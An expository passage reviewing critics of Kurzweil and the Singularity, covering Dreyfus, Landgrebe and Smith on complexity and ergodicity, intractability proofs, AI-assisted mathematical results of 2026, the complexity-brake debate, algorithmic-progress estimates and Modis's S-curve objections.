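The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that AI researchers had misunderstood how people think. The programs of the time relied on explicit facts and rules, and his argument against them runs roughly as follows:

1. Skilled people mostly do not follow rules. An experienced driver or chess player sees what a situation calls for, because of long practice and because they have a body with needs and purposes.
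2. This background skill cannot be written out as a list of facts and rules, because people need further background to know which facts are relevant.
3. Programs that rely on such lists therefore cannot match human skill.

Dreyfus's argument is about performance, and it was largely right about the programs he had in mind. It is much weaker against neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections and don't need a programmer to write out the rules. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus denied that the brain follows symbolic rules but allowed that it may be another kind of mechanical system, perhaps one like a neural network. In that case, engineers could build something similar.

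The part of the argument about the body applies to neural networks too. A system that learns only from text has never lifted a cup or been hungry, and it may lack skills that depend on such experience. This could limit what it can do in the physical world, but it matters less for work people do through a keyboard. This objection would not apply to a robot that learned by acting.

In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) also accused AI researchers of a "first step fallacy", an idea he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to treat limited early success as a sign that the whole project will succeed. Dreyfus compared it to climbing a hill and thinking that you will reach the sky if you keep going. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon made such a prediction in 1957, when he said that there were already machines that "think, that learn and create" and that they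 would handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future".

Dreyfus's objection is to a kind of evidence, and it does not show that AI is impossible. Chalmers agrees that the long series of failed predictions should make people more cautious. The objection matters more if much of the work needed to match a human mind is still unexplored. Dreyfus was writing before programs could hold a general conversation or write working software.

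### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They first set out this view in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply by a computer scientist at Smith's university, breaks the book's argument into steps, which can be shortened to these:

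1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. Such an emulation would need a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behavior.
4. It is impossible to model complex systems mathematically in this way.
5. Human-level AI is therefore impossible, and so is the Singularity.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" as a technical term for a system that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. They count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems.

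A newer essay by Landgrebe and Smith, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), bases the argument on "ergodicity". A process is ergodic if the average over a long time in one case equals the average over all possible cases at one moment. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5 percent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about half the rounds, so their money shrinks by about 5 percent a round (√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95). If players start with $100, after 100 rounds their average is about $13,000 because a few have won enormous amounts, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

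Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning. A learning program adjusts itself to fit past examples, and the theory guarantees good results only if future examples come from the same probability distribution. They argue that human behavior and its surroundings are not ergodic, so the distribution keeps changing and good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

A program may still succeed without a guarantee, as people do when they learn from the past and act in a changing world. A program can also learn some processes that are not ergodic. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether a machine will print only ones or only zeros forever. The average over all such machines is ½, but each machine's own average is 1 or 0, so the process is not ergodic. A program could still predict every later digit after seeing the first.

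Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond adequately to such processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. As materialists, they accept that the ability has a physical basis. The dispute is therefore about whether engineers could give a machine the same ability without first modelling the brain mathematically. Chalmers's evolutionary argument gives a reason to think they could, since evolution produced brains without any such model.

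Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". In his view, they show at most that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully, but conclude that nobody ever could. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no comparable proof of impossibility in their book. Landgrebe and Smith cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the revolution in mathematics that such modelling would require. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

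Rapaport also denies that AI needs a perfect model. People drive with an incomplete understanding of the road and other drivers, and a self-driving car only has to be as safe as they are. A model that included everything would be useless, because it would be as hard to deal with as the world itself.

Landgrebe and Smith also answer the argument from emulation in their essay. They accept that a computer might simulate a brain if someone supplied the equations and the exact starting state, but they say nobody could obtain these for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings that affect them. This is a serious objection to copying a particular brain particle by particle, but Chalmers's argument requires only approximate patterns of behavior. Nobody knows how much physical detail those patterns depend on.

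The rest of the essay criticizes the tests that AI companies use as evidence of progress. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On a newer test using private code, leading models initially scored about 23 percent, while similar models scored more than 70 percent on the older one. Landgrebe and Smith note that the newer problems were also harder. They concede that flawed tests do not show that an ability is missing, so this part of their essay weakens the evidence for human-level AI but does not support the claim that it is impossible.

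### A proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, tried to supply the kind of proof Rapaport found missing. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so they allow that a human-like program could exist. But they argue that nobody could find one by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

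Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the time needed to solve it grows too quickly as the problem gets larger. A computer that performs a billion steps a second can carry out 100² steps in a hundred-thousandth of a second, but would need about 40 trillion years to carry out 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no larger than her computer's memory allows, that meets this condition:

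Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

In this formula, s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviors and Bₛ contains those a person might show in that situation. If there are 1,000 possible behaviors and 10 of them are human-like, a program that chose at random would be right 1 percent of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than that, by a margin ε(n) that may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too quickly. Her method does not have to succeed every time.

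The proof uses another problem that is already known to be intractable. Someone receives a stream of examples, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short program predicts every label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to work out which. The proof then proceeds as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that always worked.
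2. Run her method on the labeled examples to get a program, and test the program on new examples.
3. If the program does better than chance, some short program predicts the labels. If repeated attempts fail, there is almost certainly no such program.
4. Her method would therefore solve the intractable problem quickly, which is impossible, so she cannot have such a method.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". It may seem human-like in casual use, but careful tests will reveal large differences. They also argue that engineers could not avoid the problem by building separate abilities and combining them, because the combination would be intractable.

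*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on data about human behavior, but the proof runs it on labeled examples that could follow almost any pattern. If the method could succeed on human data and fail on those examples, there is no contradiction. Human behavior is also far from arbitrary. For instance, people playing chess make moves that follow the rules.

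Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning, applied to photographs instead of human behavior, would prove that no program could learn to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. Neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. The reasoning would even rule out a program learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behavior mathematically and show that it is hard to learn. They would also have to account for "inductive biases", the built-in tendencies that make a learning method good at some patterns and bad at others. There is reason to doubt that such a repair is possible, since every child learns to behave like a human from a limited number of examples. Defenders of the theorem could answer that evolution gave children the right biases and that engineers may never find them. Guerzhoy claims only that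 nobody has proved human-level AI to be unachievable.

Even a valid proof that no program can match a human mind would show only that there is a limit to how closely a machine could imitate people. A program could be very unlike a human and still be much better at science or engineering, and that would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a useful test of the claims about performance because Lucas and Penrose used it as their main example of what machines cannot do, and because nobody can train a program on the solution to an unsolved problem. AI systems contributed to three major results in the second half of 2026.

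The first concerned the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown the conjecture to be false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that the counterexample takes very little time to check, but a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

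In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute matters here because it is partly about where the central idea came from. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result of their own in November.

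On the same day, November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis implies a tight limit on how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

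These results refute the claim that programs can only repeat or slightly rearrange what is in their training data. Landgrebe and Smith predicted in October 2026 that machines would fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material", but in mathematics that prediction was already wrong. The results also refute any version of the argument from Gödel that implies programs cannot contribute original ideas to difficult mathematics. The systems can help solve problems that defeated mathematicians for more than a century, even if they are decoys, as van Rooij and colleagues maintain.

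The results do not affect Lucas's literal claim, because Lean is itself a formal system, and a proof in Lean cannot establish the kind of statement that Gödel showed to be unprovable in it. They also do not show that programs can work without people, since Alpöge chose the direction of the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

Landgrebe and Smith can also point out that mathematics has fixed rules and a computer can check each step. Nobody can check a diplomatic negotiation or a business plan this way, and conditions may change before the outcome is known. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about such work. It is also no evidence about Dreyfus's claim that some skills require a body.

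The results do not answer Searle either, because a proof is valid whether or not the program that found it understood anything. In this case, people do not fully understand the proof either. Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but cannot yet explain why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

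### Obstacles other than impossibility

Chalmers considers several ways the Singularity might fail to happen even if human-level AI is possible. In one group, which he calls "correlation obstacles", machines might become far better than people at one thing, such as programming, without improving much at others, such as solving social problems or making peace. He considers the question open but suspects that enough abilities improve together for an intelligence explosion to matter. The results in mathematics show how far one ability can advance, but not how many others will follow.

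"Structural obstacles" would stop machines from improving on themselves. For example, each gain in intelligence might lead to a smaller one. "Manifestation obstacles" would keep people or machines from using an ability they had. A war might destroy the necessary industry, or governments might ban the research. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation or a deliberate effort to prevent the Singularity is the most likely obstacle. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not stop the research, because a foreign power might then build the machines first.

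In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He thought the main difficulty was finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide to when it would arrive.

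## The critics who say faster computers do not bring better software

Some of Kurzweil's critics accept that people could build a thinking machine but object to how he predicts its date. They say he extrapolates from the falling price of computing, when the hard part is the software. Kurzweil told an interviewer in 2005 that to get the software, "we need to reverse-engineer the human brain" (quoted in Econlib 2005). Much of the dispute has therefore been about how complicated the brain is and whether engineers must understand it before they can build a thinking machine.

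### Lanier on software that breaks before it bends

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, based his objection on long experience with bad programs. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked six beliefs he thought were common among technologists, including the belief that Moore's law would improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed. He thought software followed a "reverse Moore's Law", in which programs become slower and more bloated as processors get faster and memory gets cheaper.

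His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. In about 1990 the indexing took an hour. Ten years later he had a far faster laptop and had to leave the program running overnight. He gave several reasons:

- The work often grows faster than the data. For instance, a program that compares every file with every other has 10,000 times as much to do when there are 100 times as many files. On a computer 100 times as fast, it takes 100 times as long.
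- Parts of a computer improve at different rates. Hard disks had grown faster than the connections that carry data to and from them.
- Large programs contain old code from different sources, and the pieces conflict in small ways.
- Programmers who have to release new versions quickly have no time to make later work easier.

Lanier called the general problem "brittleness", meaning that software has to be perfect and breaks before it bends. He doubted that a program could escape this by improving itself, because in every example he knew, the parts of a system that change quickly cannot change very much. Germs, for example, soon evolve resistance to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. If hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, he predicted "a planet of helpdesks", where nearly everyone works to keep the computers running.

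Lanier left open whether the trouble came from human error or from the nature of software, and he admitted that speech recognition and translation had improved. Speech recognition was an important exception because its programs learned from recorded examples instead of relying only on rules written by a programmer. Programs that learn this way are much less brittle. A language model can usually answer a question that contains a misspelled word, while one wrong character in a conventional program can stop it from running.

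In his reply, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil agreed with Lanier on a different point, that subjective experience is real and important.

### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in Technology Review in October 2011. They thought a Singularity might happen one day, but expected people to be still wondering at the end of the century whether it was near. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reprints long passages from their article and from Kurzweil's reply. With the help of a reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, their argument can be set out as follows:

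1. Human-level AI needs new software, since running existing programs faster is not enough.
2. People could get this software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating a brain or by creating something equivalent from scratch.
3. All three routes require a deep scientific understanding of how thinking works.
4. That understanding will not grow exponentially, because of the complexity brake. The further scientists go, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become.
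5. Human-level AI will therefore not arrive by 2045.

Allen and Greaves support the fourth step with the history of science. In passages that *Existential risk from AI* quotes, they compare brain research to nuclear fusion and cancer research, where slow laboratory work alternates with insights that come at unpredictable times. Sometimes a new theory forces scientists to reconsider what they thought was settled.

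AI Impacts objects that Allen and Greaves's claims are too qualitative to support a date. Slow progress and a lot of remaining work do not show that researchers will miss a particular deadline unless someone measures both. The "complexity brake" would also have to slow research more than better instruments and more scientists speed it up, and Allen and Greaves did not compare these effects.

The third step is the most doubtful when applied to building AI from scratch. It assumes that engineers must understand intelligence before they can produce it, but Chalmers pointed out that evolution produced intelligence without any such understanding.

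In his reply, Kurzweil repeated his general case for the law of accelerating returns and denied that software had stopped improving. He cited a 2010 report by President Obama's science advisers, which described a standard problem in production planning. A computer would have needed 82 years to solve it in 1988 but only about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

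This example disproves any general claim that software does not improve. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because the mathematicians who worked on production planning could state their problem exactly and measure every gain. In 2011 nobody had a comparable measure of progress toward human-level AI.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Allen and Greaves rejected the duplication route with a comparison to birds. A programmer can't simulate a bird's flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together. They wrote that researchers had tried hundreds of times to link simulated neurons, using many different organisms, and had always found that they needed to know what the neurons were for.

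The economist Robin Hanson thought this was confused. In *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, he argues that people who simulate a system need to understand it only to know which details they can leave out. If the simulation includes all the details, nobody has to understand the system. For example, a recording of a song contains enough detail for a machine to play the music without any theory of music. Hanson adds that brains evolved to process signals, so their function should not depend on most of their other physical properties.

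Hanson's argument supports duplication in principle, but it depends on someone being able to make the recording. A microphone captures everything a listener will hear, whereas a scan of a dead brain shows where the cells are but not how each one responds to a signal. Allen and Greaves were asking where the information about those responses would come from.

The biologist P. Z. Myers also thought that enthusiasts made scanning sound too easy. In *Reconstructing a brain* (2015), he discussed how the neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman's laboratory was tracing cells and connections through very thin slices of brain. He concluded that such work had a very long way to go. By 2024 researchers had mapped all the connections in the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has more than half a million times as many.

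### The genome and the brain's design

Kurzweil did not propose to copy a brain blindly. He wanted to learn its methods, and he argued that these must be fairly simple because the instructions for making a brain fit into the genome. He made the following estimate in 2010:

1. The human genome has three billion base pairs, or six billion bits. That is about 800 million bytes.
2. Much of it is repetitive, so a program could compress it to about 50 million bytes.
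3. About half of this concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code.

Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called the premise "utterly false". He argued that the genome is the data and the program is the development of the whole organism, in which cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein common in the brain, whose sequence would take up about 12 bytes of code by Kurzweil's figures. But biologists couldn't learn what the protein does from its sequence. They had to change one protein at a time and measure the effect on others.

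Kurzweil used the genome again in 2011 to answer Allen's claim that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so if its design is 25 million bytes long, there are four million connections for each byte, and the genes cannot specify them individually. He concluded that the brain must contain enormous repetition, including about a billion similar pattern recognizers in the cortex and billions of repeated patterns in the cerebellum.

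The arithmetic shows that the genes cannot contain a full wiring diagram, but the finished circuits may still differ, because chance and experience also shape them. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, a blog post that reprinted the exchange, also warned against judging the rest of the brain by the cerebellum, which is simpler. Kurzweil accepted that experience adds a great deal of information but pointed out that an AI system can learn from experience too.

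A short design can also be very hard to find. There are 2^200,000,000 possible programs of 25 million bytes, and knowing the size of the right one doesn't help anyone find it. Nobody can run the genome as a program either, because it works only inside a living cell. Kurzweil was right that a compact design plus experience can produce a mind, since every child's brain develops this way, but as Myers argued, the genome's size is a very poor guide to how long engineers would need to discover such a design.

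Kurzweil protested that he had said two decades, not the one that Myers reported. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, replied that this made no difference, because exponential growth was the only reason Kurzweil had given for any date.

Myers also predicted, correctly, that by 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get a complete description of its functions. He had said that scientists could not yet manage a necessary first step, predicting the protein's shape, but in late 2020 AlphaFold, a neural network built by Google DeepMind, predicted most shapes in a standard test about as accurately as laboratory experiments. It learned from known examples, and its designers did not first need a complete theory of how proteins fold.

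### Horgan and the neural code

John Horgan, the journalist who had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil, argued that brain researchers lacked something more basic than good scans. In Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, he defines the neural code as the set of rules by which the brain turns electrical pulses into perceptions, memories and intentions. Neuroscientists had several candidates:

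- **Rate code:** the number of pulses per second carries the message. In the 1930s Edgar Adrian found that sensory neurons of frogs and eels fire faster when a stimulus is stronger.
- **Temporal code:** the exact timing of the pulses matters too. The sequences 010101 and 100011 each contain three pulses, so they mean the same thing in a rate code but can mean different things in a temporal code.
- **Population code:** the message lies in the joint activity of many neurons. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990 that neurons firing together 40 times a second are important for consciousness.
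- **"Grandmother cells":** single neurons stand for particular people or things. Koch and the surgeon Itzhak Fried found neurons in epilepsy patients that responded to pictures of Bill Clinton or Sylvester Stallone.

Whether a brain uses a rate code or a temporal code affects how much it can do. With six time slots, a rate code has only seven possible messages, from no pulses to six, while a temporal code has 2⁶ = 64. Koch thought there might be no universal code.

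Horgan also cites the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who suspected that hormones and genes also process information, so counting pulses might underestimate the brain's power by many orders of magnitude. This is a weak objection to Kurzweil's dates, because a thousandfold error would delay them by only about eight years on his curve. Not knowing the code is a more serious problem, because a faster computer cannot run a method that nobody has discovered.

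Rose also argues that even a complete recording of a person's brain could not show what that person feels. He imagined a "cerebroscope" that records everything in his brain while he watches a red bus. The recording would miss what he feels because his response depends on his whole history, including the time in childhood when a bus nearly ran him over. If Rose is right, uploading a person into a computer, as many transhumanists hope to do, would be extraordinarily difficult, but building an intelligent machine does not require copying anyone's memories.

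### Hofstadter's change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had long believed that machines might in principle match the human mind but would take hundreds of years to come close. Like Lanier, he had been struck by how rigid computers were. When he learned programming in about 1960, the slightest typing error ruined a program, and he thought of AI as the remote goal of making rigid systems behave fluidly.

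In a podcast interview posted in June 2023, Hofstadter said this whole system of beliefs was collapsing. Chess and Go programs had made him doubt it, and better translation and language models such as GPT-4 had added to his doubts. He now thought machines might soon be far more intelligent than people. Part of him expected this in five years, part in twenty, and part of him had no idea.

The Decoder, a news site, reports that he had never believed a network whose signals run in only one direction could think deeply, and that he called himself naive for it. Language models do have a kind of loop, though, because each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next. This lets them build on their earlier output, much as a person does when working on paper.

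Hofstadter's reversal is notable because he did not welcome it. He called the prospect terrifying and said it depressed him. He also continued to criticize GPT-4, which he thought might undermine the nature of truth on which society depends. But he was describing his impressions of the systems and did not measure how close they were to human ability.

### How capable AI came about

The systems that changed Hofstadter's mind came from training on huge amounts of text, not from brain scans. They are neural networks, which are only loosely modeled on neurons. In the first stage, a network predicts the next piece of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the strengths of the network's connections. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network has learned much of what it needs to write and answer questions. In a second stage, reinforcement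 learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and the program strengthens whatever led to good results.

Kurzweil was therefore wrong that the software for human-level AI would come from models of the brain. In his reply to Allen, he had already hinted that such models might not be necessary, writing that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions".

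A more general part of Kurzweil's argument has held up better. He thought the genome showed that a compact design can produce a capable system if it gets a great deal of experience. Language models fit this description, since a programmer can write the core of one in a few hundred lines of code, and training then sets billions of numbers.

The critics were wrong that scientists had to understand the mind before engineers could build capable AI. Scientists have not deciphered Horgan's neural code or developed the deep science of cognition that Allen and Greaves said was needed, yet AI systems can write working software and have helped to prove mathematical theorems. Engineers do not fully understand the networks they have trained. Allen and Greaves could still reply that these systems have not brought about a Singularity, and that the remaining steps may require such understanding. They may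 be right, but they had presented it as a condition for software far less capable than today's.

Training also gave software a measure that improves fairly predictably, which Lanier and Allen had found missing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published Anthropic's record of its falling loss over time a month after OpenAI published a similar one. Researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after the first stage, but loss does not measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning, so it covers only part of the progress.

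### The shares of compute and algorithms

Kurzweil dates progress in AI by the price of computing, a method that would look sound if better chips had produced most of that progress. Researchers test whether they did by separating the effect of the amount of calculation used in training, called compute, from that of more efficient algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a developer can train an equally good model with a third of the compute.

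Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a single scale to compare models from different years. They estimated that algorithms had become about six times as efficient each year. Other estimates vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares an older figure of about threefold a year with a new one of 16- to 60-fold.

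| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Compute needed for the same ability after two years |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 1/9 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | about 6-fold | 1/36 |
| Both stages of training, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 1/256 to 1/3,600 |

The highest figures describe how much less compute later developers need to match an ability that someone has already reached. One commenter objected that these figures depend heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

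Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time. On Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a human brain would take about 320 years to perform that many. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 percent of overall progress to algorithms. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and compute accounts for all the rest, compute grows about 3.3-fold a year at the 60 percent share, or 1.6-fold at the 80 percent share.

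The contributions of hardware and algorithms are hard to separate because some algorithms help more at larger scale. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one of the biggest gains came in 2017 and 2018, when Transformers, which can process all the words of a passage at once, replaced networks that read them one after another. The advantage of Transformers grows with the amount of compute, so they would have helped less without better hardware. Another gain came in 2022, when researchers corrected a mistaken rule about how to divide compute between a larger network and more text.

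Compute also helps researchers find better algorithms, because they need it to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this effect in its model, so slower growth in compute would also slow progress in algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he credits algorithms with most of the recent gains.

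Lanier, Allen and Greaves were right that cheaper hardware alone would not produce intelligent software, but they wrongly expected software to remain the slow part. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. A complexity brake strong enough to stop AI should have slowed progress instead. The acceleration roughly coincided with a shift to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering.

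### What language models still do badly

Lanier warned in 2000 that a machine can pass the Turing test because people lower their standards. His example was Americans who borrow money they do not need so that simple programs will rate their credit well. Scores on standard tests could mislead in a similar way if people treated them as equivalent to useful work.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI's staff gave six recent models tasks drawn from the group's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. None of the models met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analyzing a data center. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index.

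On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which could be an especially serious weakness because a system that cannot recognize better work has difficulty improving its own. The test covers one organization's tasks, so it does not show how models would do in other jobs. Together with the mathematical results of 2026, the test suggests that AI can be much better at mathematics than at the ordinary work of a research office.

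Two well-known skeptics of language models have explanations for such gaps. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives his view some support, because every step was checked in a formal language, though some of the ideas came from a neural network. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that a system trained mainly on text does not learn how the physical world behaves, and that larger language models will not fix this. Epoch's tasks were office work, so they cannot settle LeCun's objection. A better test would be whether robots controlled by such models can handle unfamiliar objects and places.

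## Do the exponential trends last, and have Kurzweil's forecasts come true?

Kurzweil's dates hold only if computing keeps improving exponentially into the 2040s. The physicist Theodore Modis expects the exponential trends to level off before then, and the economist William Nordhaus has looked for signs that computers are speeding up the whole economy. Kurzweil has published dated forecasts since the 1980s, and many of the dates have passed.

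### Exponential curves and S-curves

In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, Modis (2006) argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long and that all natural growth eventually levels off along a logistic curve, or S-curve. Bess points out that even the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb stops once it has used up its fuel or blown it apart.

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, gives the formula for a logistic curve:

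X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α is the steepness. The speed of growth is proportional both to the level already reached and to the distance left to the ceiling. Early on, that distance is nearly all of M, so the formula gives almost the same values as the exponential M × e^(α(t − t₀)).

The gap between the two curves, as a percentage of the S-curve's value, depends only on how close the S-curve is to its ceiling. When the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by p/(1 − p). The gap is 1 percent when p is 0.01, 15 percent when p is 0.13 and 100 percent at the midpoint. Modis thinks most people would agree that the curves are clearly different once the gap reaches 15 percent.

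For example, suppose that a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year:

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1 million | S-curve with a ceiling of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 32,767 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 115,883 | 131,055 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 512,000 | 1.05 million |
| 25 | 33.6 million | 971,000 | 32.5 million |

After fifteen years, a thousandfold difference in the ceiling changes the data by only about 3 percent. The machines on Kurzweil's chart of computing power differ from the trend by much more than that, so a curve fitted to them cannot show whether there is a distant ceiling.

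### Modis's attempts to find the ceiling

Kurzweil writes that many trends are approaching the "knee" of the curve, where exponential growth starts to look explosive. Modis objects that an exponential curve has no knee, because where it seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the chart. He still uses the idea to estimate ceilings, taking the knee as the time when growth begins to affect society seriously.

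For American oil, Modis places the knee in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses for personal transport. By then the country had produced about 7 percent of the total output he projects from his S-curve. From this and two similar cases, he concludes that a trend can grow at most about 14-fold after its knee. In 2006 he had allowed a factor of 100, which put the limit for supercomputers below 10²⁵ operations per second, while Kurzweil expected 10⁵⁰ or more.

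This method requires someone to decide when the effects became serious, and small changes in the data can move the ceiling a lot. When Modis fitted an S-curve to world population in the twentieth century, the ceiling was about 9 billion. When he fitted one to estimates at 50-year intervals since the time of Christ, it was 1.75 trillion, nearly 200 times as high. He gives an uncertainty of up to 75 percent for the larger figure, which is far too small to explain the difference.

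Several of the forecasts in his 2012 chapter have also failed:

- He expected internet use to level off at 72 percent of Americans and, for the time being, at a third of people outside the United States and the European Union. More than 90 percent of Americans now use the internet, as do more than two-thirds of the world's people.
- He expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012 had 3.1 billion, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion.
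- He expected American economic growth to slow progressively from 2013. It was faster in 2023 and 2024 than in 2013.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but argues that a new paradigm takes over when the old one levels off. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, adds that the physics of computation sets limits, which he expects us to reach late in this century. Modis replies that a series of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve. Italy built its railways in three waves, for example, and then the whole network stopped growing, which shows that a succession of paradigms can end. But Modis was wrong about how soon the growth of computing would end, and his method can't reliably predict when it will.

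### Lists of milestones and counts of inventions

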